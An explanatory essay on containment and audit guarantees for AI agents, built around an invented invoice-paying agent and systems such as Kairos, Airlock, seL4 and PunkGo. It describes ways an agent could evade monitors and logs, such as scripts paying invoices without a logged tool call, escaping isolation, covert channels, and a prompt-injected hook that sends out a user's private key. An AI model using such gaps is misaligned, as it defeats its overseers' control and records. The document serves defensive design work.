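# What containment and audit records can guarantee for AI agents, given the size of their trusted computing base

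## What is a trusted computing base, and what does it mean for an AI agent?

The trusted computing base of a computer system (trusted base for short) is all the hardware, firmware, software and configuration whose failure could break a stated security property of that system. Security engineers use the term to separate these parts from those that can misbehave without breaking the property. The distinction now matters for AI agents, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by calling tools in a loop.

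Companies that run AI agents claim that an agent is contained, meaning that it can access only certain files, reach only certain network addresses or spend only a limited amount of money. They also claim that a log shows what the agent did. Both claims depend on systems around the model, such as a virtual machine, a network filter and the program that writes the log.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy. Read strictly, this covers only the parts built for protection. A definition that counts every part whose failure can break security is broader. It includes the graphics driver on many machines, which runs with the operating system's full privileges, so a bug in it can give an intruder control of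 the whole machine. It also includes a firewall's settings, because a mistyped line can do the same damage even if the software has no bugs.

### Trusted and trustworthy

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sorts components into three classes. A trusted component enforces policy on other components, and "the system's security depends on flawless operation of the component". In this technical sense, "trusted" does not imply approval. A benign component enforces no policy but holds sensitive permissions, and designers assume that it will do harm only by accident. An untrusted component has an unknown or suspicious origin, and designers must treat it as deliberately malicious.

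A component is therefore trusted because of its position in the system. In the same sense, a landlord who keeps a spare key is trusted even if he is dishonest, because he can walk in. Whether he is trustworthy is a separate question that takes evidence to answer, such as references or a record of good conduct. For software, the evidence could be a test, a review or a proof. Engineers can add a component to the trusted base without anyone having examined it, so calling it trusted is more a warning than praise.

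*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* says that "a trusted system must be trusted for something", and people might rely on the same system to keep secrets, steer a shuttle launch or find court opinions. Each property claimed for a system therefore has its own trusted base, and a part that is harmless for one claim may be critical for another.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of what a protective component must be like comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted one computer to serve people with different security clearances at the same time. Guards, locks and encrypted lines kept outsiders away, but they gave no protection against what the report calls the malicious user, a person with legitimate access who can write programs and run them on the machine.

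*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) uses the term "malicious user" to spare designers a futile argument about motives, since the defence is the same against a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk. This reasoning carries over well to AI agents, because an agent that runs code is in the malicious user's position. It may do harm because its model made a mistake, because it pursues a goal that nobody gave it, or because of a prompt injection (text planted in a web page or document that steers the model). The component that has to stop it does not need to identify the cause.

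The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

It must be tamperproof. If a user can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, its checks mean nothing.

The enforcement mechanism must always be invoked. If the designers exempt some programs from checking, perhaps for speed, those programs can do whatever the mechanism is meant to prevent. They therefore become part of the trusted computing base, even if nobody lists them there, and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify.

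The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which Anderson equates with being able to prove it correct. A huge monitor might meet the other two requirements, tamper resistance and constant invocation, but its owner would have no grounds for saying so because nobody could check it completely.

Attacking a system cannot show that it is secure. The Air Force and others had hired "tiger teams" to break into their computers, and Anderson noted that no known team had yet failed. A failure would show only that one team, with its particular skills, had found no way in. Reading the code works if there is little of it, but Anderson judged it virtually impossible to validate the design of the operating systems of the day, and saw no practical way to check every path the running system could take.

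GCOS III, an operating system for large Honeywell computers, shows how the requirements work together. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson thought the number of successful break-ins was enough to show that it was not tamper resistant.

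A mechanism that meets all three requirements still depends on things outside itself. Anderson lists them: the system must identify its users, guards and locks must protect the equipment, the communication lines must be secure, and the hardware must work.

### An agent that pays invoices

An invented company shows where these ideas apply to an agent. The company uses one to pay its suppliers.

The model is a large language model that runs on a provider's servers and can only receive and return text. The harness is the program that makes it an agent, and it runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor keeps separate from the real one, the host. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, which are the operations the model may request. The three tools here run code, fetch web pages and pay invoices. When the model's reply contains a tool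 request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until a reply marks the task as finished.

The edge of the virtual machine is the isolation boundary. The only network path across it leads to this system's monitor, a proxy on the host that relays traffic only to destinations on a list. The payment connector, a small service that holds the company's bank credentials, is also outside the virtual machine and is on the proxy's list. It turns the agent's tool call into a request that the bank's computers accept, and returns the bank's answer. The recorder is a few lines of code in the harness that write one log entry for each tool call.

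A paper supplier sends invoice 118, for 1,840 euros. The model issues a call to run a script that extracts the amount and account number, and the harness runs it in the virtual machine. The script leaves behind a temporary file, which changes nothing outside the virtual machine. The model then requests the supplier's web page to check the account number, and the proxy allows the request because the supplier is on the list. Next, the model issues a payment call, which the harness passes through the proxy to the connector. The connector instructs the bank, the bank responds, and the recorder logs that the agent paid invoice 118. The payment is an effect, meaning a change that people can observe outside the isolation boundary.

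In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built with roughly this design, for agents that write software. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, its network traffic passes through a proxy, and a monitor on the host can release an operation, refuse it or hold it for a later decision. They placed the monitor at the boundary because an agent can act without using its declared tools. In the invoice system, for example, the model could write a script that contacts the connector directly. A check on the list of tool calls would miss this, but the script's traffic would still have to cross the boundary.

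Whether the proxy counts as a reference monitor depends on details that a system diagram would probably omit. If the virtual machine can also reach an internal package server without going through the proxy, the proxy is not always invoked, and the package server is part of the trusted computing base. If the list of permitted destinations is in a folder that the virtual machine shares with the host, the agent can edit the list, so the proxy is not tamperproof.

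Which parts belong to the trusted base depends on the claim. If the company claims that the agent contacts only listed destinations, the trusted base includes the proxy, its list, the hypervisor, the host and the hardware. It excludes the recorder, because errors in the log would not affect that claim. If the company claims that the log contains every payment, the trusted base includes the recorder and the harness that contains it. Designs also differ in which parts they trust. *Trinity*, a design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), includes its connectors and log in the trusted base and leaves out the language model, as does *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026). Christodorescu and colleagues, however, find that in many agent systems the model has become a central trusted part.

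### How to state a guarantee

Since every protection relies on something, a guarantee has to name what it relies on. Let T be a set of trusted components, A a set of assumptions, V an adversary and P a property. The guarantee then has this form:

If every component in T works as specified and every assumption in A holds, then P holds against V.

"The agent cannot reach the internet" is an unconditional claim, and it contains only one of these parts, a vague P. The conditional version for the invoice system is that no program in the virtual machine can open a connection to an unlisted address, even when an attacker controls everything that runs there, provided that three conditions hold. The hardware, the host and the hypervisor must keep the virtual machine's programs inside it, the virtual machine must have no network path except the one to the proxy, and the proxy must refuse every destination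 missing from its list.

The rewriting also corrects the property, which was false as originally stated because the agent reaches the internet whenever it looks up a supplier. The proxy can prevent direct connections to unlisted addresses. If a listed website forwards messages elsewhere, the agent's data can still travel on from there without violating the guarantee.

The form is also useful after an incident. If P failed against V, some component in T broke or some assumption in A was false, so investigators know to check T and A. P may still hold by luck when a component in T breaks, but nobody has a reason to rely on it any longer.

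Hempel and colleagues specify each part. T consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. They assume that the monitored channels are the only ones leading out, and that the company providing the model does not collude with the attacker. Their adversary is an agent that may attempt any operation. Against this adversary, they guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The guarantees do not cover escapes from the isolation layer, covert channels (hidden ways of passing information, for instance through timing), loss of availability, or harm done by the agent's answer alone. The first exclusion follows from including the isolation layer in T, since trusting that layer means assuming that nothing escapes from it.

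*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes its guarantees conditional on stated assumptions, and it assumes a stronger adversary. The agent may have taken over its virtual machine, including the operating system, and the host may be helping it. T therefore can't include the host, so *Airlock* relies instead on the processor's protection features, firmware, and a second virtual machine that does the checking and logging. Both systems could carry the label "the agent's network access is under policy control", but a buyer who read only the label would miss that a compromised host defeats the other system and not *Airlock*. The *Airlock* guarantees don't cover misuse of remote services that the policy permits. This exclusion matters for the invoice company because it includes a payment to a fraudster through the proper connector.

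The proofs in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), which concern agents that change shared data, assume that trusted components are correct and that they stop when they fail. The proofs don't cover a component that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Connectors and recorders can fail this way, by reporting a success that did not happen.

### Three properties of a record

Claims about logs need the same treatment, and "the log is reliable" runs together three properties that can fail separately.

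Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. An employee who opens the stored log and changes 1,840 euros to 1,480 violates its integrity. A hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it, can expose such a change.

Completeness means that every event in scope has an entry. Suppose the agent's own script contacts the connector and pays invoice 119. The harness makes no tool call for this payment, so the recorder writes nothing. The log is missing a payment even though its existing entries are unaltered.

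Accuracy means that each entry matches what happened. Suppose the bank accepts the instruction for invoice 118, then rejects it an hour later because the account is closed. The connector had already reported success, so the invoice is marked "paid" in the log. That entry is false, even though the log isn't missing an entry for the event and nobody has altered it.

Auditors have long made a similar distinction. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (all the events are in the record). An invented entry fails on occurrence, and counts here as a failure of accuracy. Whether the agent was allowed to do what the log shows is a separate question. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on records of decisions, likewise separates a record's fidelity from conformance.

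According to Zhao, how far a record can be relied on depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In a hypothetical example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log records the delivery. The firm's rules require an approval from its authorization server, but that server's log contains none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. An auditor with only the agent's log could not have shown this.

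## Which parts of an agent system must be trusted, and how much does their size matter?

A conditional guarantee depends on a set of trusted components, so somebody has to identify them all, including those a system diagram leaves out.

### Listing the trusted base

To identify the parts that must be trusted, an engineer first writes down a single property, precisely enough that an investigator could tell whether a given event violated it. The engineer then lists every component that could break the property by failing, whether by accident or under an attacker's control, and repeats the check for everything those components depend on. A proxy, for instance, runs on a host, reads a policy file, receives new versions through an update channel, and takes commands from administrators who log in through an identity service. Any of these can change what the proxy lets through. The search ends at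 parts the company can neither inspect nor replace, such as the processor, and has to assume work.

Suppose the invoice company makes two claims. The network claim is that no program in the virtual machine connects to an address that isn't on the proxy's list. The payment claim is that the log records every payment the bank makes under the connector's credentials.

| Component | Could its failure break the network claim? | Could its failure break the payment claim? |
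|---|---|---|
| Hardware, firmware, host, hypervisor | Yes: they keep the agent's programs inside the virtual machine | Yes: they can alter the harness, the connector or the stored log |
| Proxy | Yes: it refuses unlisted addresses | Yes: if it relays a payment request twice, the second payment may have no entry |
| Destination list and network settings | Yes: one wrong line opens a path | No: a wider list gives the agent no bank credentials |
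| Payment connector | No: it runs outside the virtual machine | Yes: it could pay without a request from the harness |
| Store for the bank credentials | No | Yes: a thief could use them to pay from another machine |
| Language model, its scripts, the virtual machine's operating system | No | Yes: a script can call the connector directly or stop the recorder |
| Harness and recorder | No | Yes: they write the entries |
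| Log storage | No | Yes: a full or erased disk loses entries |
| Update channel, identity service, administrators | Yes: they can replace the proxy or edit its list | Yes: they can replace the recorder or erase the log |

The lists differ most in what runs inside the virtual machine. The payment claim depends on all of it, including the language model, but the network claim depends on none of it.

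That results from one design decision, to put the recorder in the harness. If the connector wrote the entry instead, before it contacted the bank, then the model, the harness and the virtual machine's operating system would no longer be on the list of parts that must be trusted for payments. The log would then include some payments that the bank refused, so the company would still need a way to record outcomes.

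The update channel, the identity service and the administrators appear in both columns, though few people would call them part of the agent. An intruder who can push updates, for example, can replace the proxy without finding a flaw in it.

### Four ways to isolate an agent

The first row of the table covers the host and the hypervisor, which together may contain millions of lines of code. How many of those lines must be trusted depends on how the company isolates the agent.

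The lightest common way to contain an agent is a process sandbox, the basis of Linux containers. The agent's programs run as ordinary processes on the host, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, limits which files, networks and resources they can use. Their system calls (the requests that programs make to a kernel) go straight to the host's kernel. A filter can block some of these calls, but *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) points out that blocking a call may break a program that needs it. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on version 7.2-rc1 in June 2026 and reported about 32.4 million lines of code. The 43 million in the title also includes comments, blank lines and documentation.

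gVisor puts another program between the agent and that kernel. This program, the Sentry, intercepts the agent's system calls and carries them out with its own version of the Linux functions. A second process, the Gofer, handles requests that the Sentry is too restricted to serve. The Sentry still needs the host kernel, but through a filter that blocks, in most configurations, calls such as those for starting programs and opening network connections. The only available size for gVisor is a rough one from a blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, which puts it at around two hundred thousand lines of the language Go.

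Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor that Amazon built for its Lambda service. A virtual machine monitor sets up a virtual machine and imitates its devices. Each of Firecracker's small virtual machines, called microVMs, has its own Linux kernel. The operator can treat that kernel as hostile because the processor and KVM, a part of the host kernel, confine it. Agache and colleagues wrote Firecracker to replace QEMU, an older monitor with more than 1.4 million lines of code. To make it smaller, they left out features such as USB, graphics and sound devices, and it cannot start Windows without significant changes. They also used the host's scheduler, memory manager and disk handling instead of writing new ones, which they acknowledge enlarges the trusted base.

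seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the functions that cannot run anywhere else. Drivers, file systems and networking run as separate processes with no special privileges. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

| Isolation layer | What the operator trusts | Lines of code | What people have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox on Linux | The host kernel, the sandbox settings, the hardware | 32.4 million (Linux 7.2-rc1, June 2026) | Nothing about the kernel as a whole |
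| gVisor | The Sentry, the Gofer, the host kernel behind the filter, the hardware | About 200,000 (version and date unknown), plus the host kernel | Nothing about the layer as a whole |
| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker, KVM, the rest of the host kernel, the hardware | About 50,000 in Firecracker, tests included, and 120,000 in KVM (February 2020), plus the rest of the host kernel | Nothing about the layer as a whole |
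| seL4 | The kernel, the process that first hands out permissions, drivers with direct access to memory, the hardware | 10,000 to 12,000 (March 2026) | The C code matches its specification; further security proofs on some processors |

The counts cover different things. The Linux figure includes drivers for hardware that the company will never own, and the Firecracker figure is six years old. seL4 has no file system, networking or drivers, so its figure leaves out nearly everything an agent needs to work. An agent that uses ordinary Linux tools would have to run in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Heiser notes that each virtual machine has its own monitor, and that a faulty monitor cannot break the isolation between machines.

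### What seL4's proof covers

The developers first completed the central proof, of functional correctness, in 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes, which rules out crashes, buffer overflows and any other departure from the specification. Because the specification itself could be bad, the developers also proved that a kernel meeting it can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability.

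The seL4 kernel could be verified because it is small. Heiser reports that the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, and that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a kernel with a specification a thousand times larger would take a million times the work. Splitting a specification of size n into k separate modules could in theory cut the effort from n² to n²/k, but Heiser considers this highly optimistic, and a minimal kernel's functions depend on each other too much to separate well. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify therefore still applies fifty years later.

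seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what a user still has to take on trust. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, which enter and leave the kernel and operate the hardware directly, must be correct. So must about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware must work as the formal model describes, with nobody tampering with it, and the kernel must manage the processor's caches and address-translation memory properly. For virtual memory, the developers worked out by hand which conditions they needed to prove, and they admit that they could have missed one. They also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but they consider errors there much less likely.

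Two more assumptions are important for an agent's host. The first is that devices that write directly to memory, such as network and graphics cards, are absent or behave properly. The proof depends on this because such a device could overwrite the kernel, and the developers say that the drivers need verification too. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can limit which memory a device reaches, but none of the configurations in seL4's *Verified Configurations* accounts for one. The second assumption is that no secrets leak through timing. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, and the developers know that the model omits some.

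What has been proved about seL4 also depends on the processor. For ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes a further proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler. On the 64-bit x86 processors common in servers, seL4's verified configuration is proved only for functional correctness and excludes hypervisor mode, which seL4 would use to run the agent's virtual machine. A company that moved its invoice agent to seL4 on such a server would therefore be using an unverified configuration. The verified configuration for 64-bit Arm includes hypervisor mode. All the proofs apply to a single processor core, although Heiser reports work on extending them.

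### A calculation about size, and its limits

Most trusted code has no proof, and its owner can only estimate how many flaws it contains. Suppose it has on average d exploitable flaws per thousand lines, and there are L thousand lines. The expected number of flaws is dL. If flaws occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is

P(no exploitable flaw) = exp(−dL)

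Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Most bugs are no use to an attacker. If code has one bug per thousand lines and one bug in a hundred is exploitable, it has on average one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines. The chance of no exploitable flaw is then 0.90 for 10,000 lines, 0.37 for 100,000 lines and about 0.00005 for a million. The flaw rate is a guess, but at any fixed rate, the chance that ten times as much code has no exploitable flaw is the original chance to the tenth power.

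Proving code correct reduces the number of lines that count in the formula. If seL4's assumptions about its hardware and devices hold, only its roughly 1,500 lines of unproved assembly and start-up code count, and the formula gives 0.98. For Firecracker and KVM together, at 170,000 lines, it gives 0.18. But Firecracker also relies on the rest of the host's Linux kernel, and including those 32.4 million lines brings the result to practically zero, as it is for a plain process sandbox. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a microVM from a process sandbox, although a microVM gives the agent far less access to the host.

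Line count is misleading here because it includes code that the agent cannot reach. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the Linux source is drivers. AMD's graphics driver alone has about 6.35 million lines, and it never runs on a server without an AMD graphics card. Flaws are also unevenly spread among the parts that do run. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine monitor uses mostly that code. This protection lasts only while the monitor works, because an intruder who takes it over can try any rarely used calls that the monitor's own filter allows.

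The number of different requests an interface accepts matters separately from the amount of code behind it, because an attacker can try each kind of request and a reviewer has to check it. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224, plus 52 kinds of device request, according to a count quoted by Agache and colleagues. Firecracker gives a virtual machine little more than a disk, a network card and a serial console.

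gVisor exposes another fault in the formula. It adds 200,000 lines to the system, so by the formula it makes matters worse. Yet an agent has to defeat the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host kernel through the Sentry's filter. Suppose the filter leaves 50,000 lines of the kernel within reach. With d at 0.01, the Sentry has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.86 and the reachable kernel code with probability 0.39. If the two are independent, the chance that both do is 0.34, which leaves a 0.66 chance that no complete route exists. Simply adding up the lines would give 0.08. Layers are worth having when an attacker needs a flaw in each of them.

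Using several virtual machine monitors provides less protection if their flaws are related. Firecracker began with parts of crosvm, Google's monitor for Chrome OS, and shares much code with Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, so a mistake in the shared code could be present in all three. Copies of a single system are the extreme case. If a company runs a thousand identical hosts, either all of them are free of flaws or none are, and an attack that works on one works on all.

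Finally, a configuration mistake does not increase L. The company could run its agent on a perfect hypervisor and still leave an unprotected administration service where the virtual machine can reach it. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker does not need to break out of a sandbox if a vulnerable service on the host is open to the network.

For these reasons, the formula's result is not worth quoting as a measure of a system's security. The formula is still useful for comparing two versions of a component that have the same interface and do the same job, and the smaller version is usually preferable.

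### When finding flaws becomes cheap

The formula gives the chance that no flaw exists, but an attacker can only exploit a flaw after finding it. If q is the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw before the system's owner fixes it, the chance that the attacker finds none in time is exp(−qdL).

With d still at 0.01 and a million lines of reachable code, q might be 0.01 if finding flaws takes a specialist weeks, which gives the owner a 0.90 chance of avoiding compromise. If an AI model can search the whole source with little effort and q rises to 0.5, the chance falls to 0.007. For 10,000 lines, the same rise in q lowers the chance only from 0.999 to 0.95. These values of q are invented, but they show that easier searching matters much more for large trusted bases. Such bases have been safer in practice than their size suggests because searching them took so much work, and the models of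 2026 remove that protection by making the search easy.

Defenders can search with the same models, and every flaw they fix first lowers d. They also have the advantage of seeing their own configuration and unpublished code. But they must find the flaw, repair it without breaking anything and install the repair on every host, while an attacker needs only one unpatched host. With AI agents, the model searching for flaws may be the one inside the sandbox, so a company that switches its agent to a more capable model may raise q without changing its trusted code.

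### A language model as a trusted component

The payment claim also depended on the language model, whose size can't be meaningfully measured in lines of code. Other designs trust a model more openly, for instance by using one to check whether a payment looks legitimate.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trusted base as something an attacker cannot influence. A model that reads suppliers' invoices fails this test, because anyone who sends an invoice can give it text to read. The researchers compare trusting a model to relying on a memory protection bit that works only some of the time. The bit marks an area of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program, and other defences depend on it working every time.

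Their example is a model acting as a reference monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A real attacker would do better by learning from each refusal and reusing whatever works. Christodorescu and colleagues add that attackers can use optimisation methods to find harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation, and that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy.

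A model's 1% failure rate is an average over some set of test inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs on which the model fails. Other trusted components can also fail by chance, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in seL4's memory and someone could guess a cryptographic key. But an attacker can't direct cosmic rays, and the chance of guessing a key is known and tiny. An operator can remove the randomness by making a model give the same answer to the same input every time, but it will then fail on the same inputs every time. Opacity is a harder problem than randomness because a reviewer cannot find those inputs by reading the model, as she could with a short program.

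Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using outside information to correct a model's decisions. They cite SkillFence, which checks a voice assistant's interpretation of a command against the user's browsing history and installed apps. Such checks reduce mistakes, but they call building provable defences on a probabilistic trusted base "perhaps impossible".

### Two designs that keep the model outside

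The alternative is to let the model propose actions and have ordinary code decide whether to allow them and record each decision. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* proposes a layer of software between agents and an existing operating system such as Linux. The layer's trusted base includes the policy engine, the code that checks permissions and passes on tool calls, the sandbox controls and the audit subsystem. It must add every decision, including refusals, to an append-only record before the agent's next turn. If the policy engine or the audit store stops working, the system should refuse actions that have outside effects.

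The paper states these rules as invariants but does not prove them, and it lists verifying the enforcement code as an open problem. If the layer runs as an ordinary program, it depends on the operating system and the network to close every route around it, so they must be trusted as well.

Some of its policies also depend on a model. A rule might forbid the agent to send confidential documents outside the company, with a statistical classifier deciding which documents are confidential. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* places such classifiers outside the trusted base, on the grounds that their outputs are enforced deterministically. Under the listing procedure, however, the classifier is trusted for the property that confidential documents stay inside the company. If it labels a confidential contract as public, the enforcement code will correctly let the contract out, and the property fails.

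In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) builds PunkGo, a recorder for agents on a person's own computer. PunkGo consists of an event log, a permission checker, a budget that limits how much each agent can do, a checker for the format of submissions and a component that produces proofs about the log. All of these are trusted, while agents, tools and the network are not. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo checks the permissions and the budget, then logs the action. PunkGo can also hold chosen kinds of action until a person approves them. Zhang measured a typical delay of about 1.3 milliseconds for actions that change something, negligible compared with the time a language model takes to reply.

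Zhang assumes that PunkGo's code is correct, the hardware works, the agent is untrusted, and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash (a short fingerprint of data). PunkGo's guarantees rest on proof sketches that have not been machine-checked, although the paper sometimes calls it a "verified kernel". It is a kernel only by analogy, since it runs as an ordinary program, on Windows 11 in Zhang's tests. The four assumptions do not mention the operating system, but Zhang excludes attackers with full control of it, who could stop PunkGo, rewrite the stored log and recompute its hashes. Under the listing procedure, this exclusion adds the operating system and everyone with administrator rights to the trusted base, so a recorder of modest size depends on tens of millions of lines of code.

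The completeness guarantee is also narrower than the paper's stated aim of recording every agent action. It covers only submitted actions that pass the permission check and fit the budget. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, of which 5 broke the agent's permissions. PunkGo logged the other 15 but not those 5. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from this log that an agent had probed its limits, whereas *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* requires an entry for each refusal. Zhang defends this choice by arguing that long probing would use up much of the budget, and mentions logging refusals as an optional extension.

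PunkGo records actions but does not carry them out. The agent runs each command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of these values, but not whether they match what happened. Something else must confine the agent. If the invoice agent's script paid invoice 119 and submitted nothing, the log would have no entry for the payment, and all of PunkGo's guarantees would still hold. The agent therefore remains in the trusted base for the payment claim, unless something outside its control, such as the payment connector, blocks the payment until PunkGo has logged the request.

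## What does containment guarantee while the trusted parts work?

PunkGo leaves it to another mechanism to confine the agent. Kairos is one such mechanism. Hempel and colleagues put a monitor at the edge of an agent's virtual machine, and they define what the monitor sees and does precisely enough for a reader to check which guarantees follow.

### Events, effects and decisions

The monitor has no view of the model's reasoning or of the programs running in the virtual machine. It sees only the operations that cross the boundary, and Kairos represents each one as an event with five parts:

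e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

Here ch is the channel, dir the direction (in or out), op the operation, obj the outside source or target, and v the content. Kairos has one channel for files in the user's working directory, one for the network, and a control channel that carries the task in and the answer out. When the invoice agent sends an instruction to the payment connector, the event is an outgoing request on the network channel, with the connector's address as its object and the amount and account number in its content. The event looks the same whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the model wrote.

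In order of time, the events form the trace, σ = e₁e₂…eₙ. Outgoing events such as file writes and network requests are effects. For each effect eᵢ, the monitor makes a decision δ that can depend on everything in the trace before it:

δ(σᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

Deferring an effect means holding it back until the monitor has made a final decision. The observable sequence, obs(σ), lists the released effects in the order the monitor released them. That order may differ from the order in the trace, because the monitor can release an effect long after the agent attempted it.

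The three guarantees follow almost directly from these definitions. Only a release puts an effect into obs(σ), so every effect that reaches the outside has passed the monitor. Kairos counts an effect as irreversible from the moment it enters obs(σ), so no effect becomes irreversible before its release. A refused effect never enters obs(σ), so nobody outside can observe it. The argument doesn't depend on why the agent acts as it does, just as with Anderson's malicious user.

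The argument is short, and the guarantees depend mostly on the assumptions that no other channels exist and that the host, the isolation layer and the monitor work correctly. If an effect left through another channel, it would be missing from σ, and the guarantees would be false for it.

The remaining assumption is that the company providing the model does not collude with the attacker. The agent has to send its context to the provider to get each reply, so Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always releases it. An invoice agent that has read a confidential contract will normally have sent the contract's text to the provider. Hempel and colleagues therefore treat the provider as inside the containment boundary, along with the agent. A company that runs the model within the virtual machine can drop this assumption.

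### How the monitor holds an effect

A monitor that has to decide immediately often lacks the evidence to decide well. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads a set-up guide on the web containing an instruction to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Legitimate projects routinely use such hooks, but an attacker can use one to steal keys. Kairos lets the agent install the hook provisionally and continue working. When the agent next saves a new version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The monitor refuses that request and, with this evidence, discards the hook as well. If the monitor could only allow or refuse the installation, it would have had to refuse legitimate hooks too or leave this one in place.

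Kairos holds effects differently depending on the target. For files, it puts a writable layer over a read-only view of the working directory. The agent sees the two merged, as if its changes had already taken place, but the real directory stays the same. The monitor releases the changes by merging the writable layer into the directory, or refuses them by discarding the layer.

The monitor can't make a provisional copy of a bank, and nobody can recall a request once the bank has it. If the agent needs only a confirmation, the proxy can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply, called a stub. The prototype does this for web requests whose method marks them as changing something, which would normally include a payment. When the agent fetches a page, it needs the actual page to continue and the proxy can't make one up, so the monitor must decide on the request before sending it.

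The agent's later steps may build on an effect while the monitor holds it, so Kairos groups those steps with the effect and releases or discards them together. The prototype can keep only one group open. It has to release or discard that group when the monitor needs to hold another effect, when something derived from a stub is about to leave the virtual machine, or when the task ends.

Discarding the group does not change the model's context, which may still contain a stub confirming a payment that was never sent. Kairos therefore sends the agent a notice listing the effects it withheld. A recorder in the harness would also keep the false confirmation, because it would have logged the stub as the connector's reply.

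### What a monitor gains by holding effects

Two older bodies of theory show how much the ability to hold effects is worth. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. In a safety property, every violation becomes final at some point in the run, after which no continuation can repair it. If P(σ) means that run σ obeys the property, and σ′ ≤ σ means that σ′ is a finite beginning of σ, the definition is:

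if not P(σ), then there is some σ′ ≤ σ such that not P(τ) for every τ with σ′ ≤ τ

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states: it starts in one that permits everything, and moves to the other when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and he warns that some may be buried deep in the system. Placing the monitor at the isolation boundary reduces this problem, because a program has far fewer ways to cross the boundary than to produce a message.

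Many reasonable rules are not safety properties. Suppose the invoice company requires every payment to have a matching entry in its ledger, but lets the agent make the payment and the entry in either order. A payment without an entry then breaks the rule only until the agent writes the entry. If the agent pays first, a monitor that can only allow the payment or stop the agent has to risk one of two errors: the agent may crash before writing the entry, or the monitor may interrupt a run that would have obeyed the rule. A monitor that can hold effects avoids both by holding the payment until the agent writes the entry, and then releasing them together.

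*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own, including ones they suppressed earlier. To enforce a policy, such a monitor, called an edit automaton, must ensure that everything observable obeys the policy and that a run which already obeys it keeps its meaning. The paper proves that, for programs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any policy that a computer can check on one run at a time. The automaton holds every action until the run so far obeys the policy, then releases the held actions. If the run never obeys the policy again, the automaton never releases the remaining actions.

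For programs that may run forever, the guaranteed gain is smaller. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that edit automata can still enforce every safety property that a computer can check, as long as a program that hasn't acted yet satisfies it. They can also enforce rules about repeated transactions, such as the ledger rule if the agent completes each pair before starting another. But they can't in general enforce a rule that the program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, a program can keep opening one before it closes another, so there is never a point when everything it has opened is closed. Similarly, if an invoice agent always had one payment waiting for its ledger entry, the monitor would hold all the agent's actions indefinitely.

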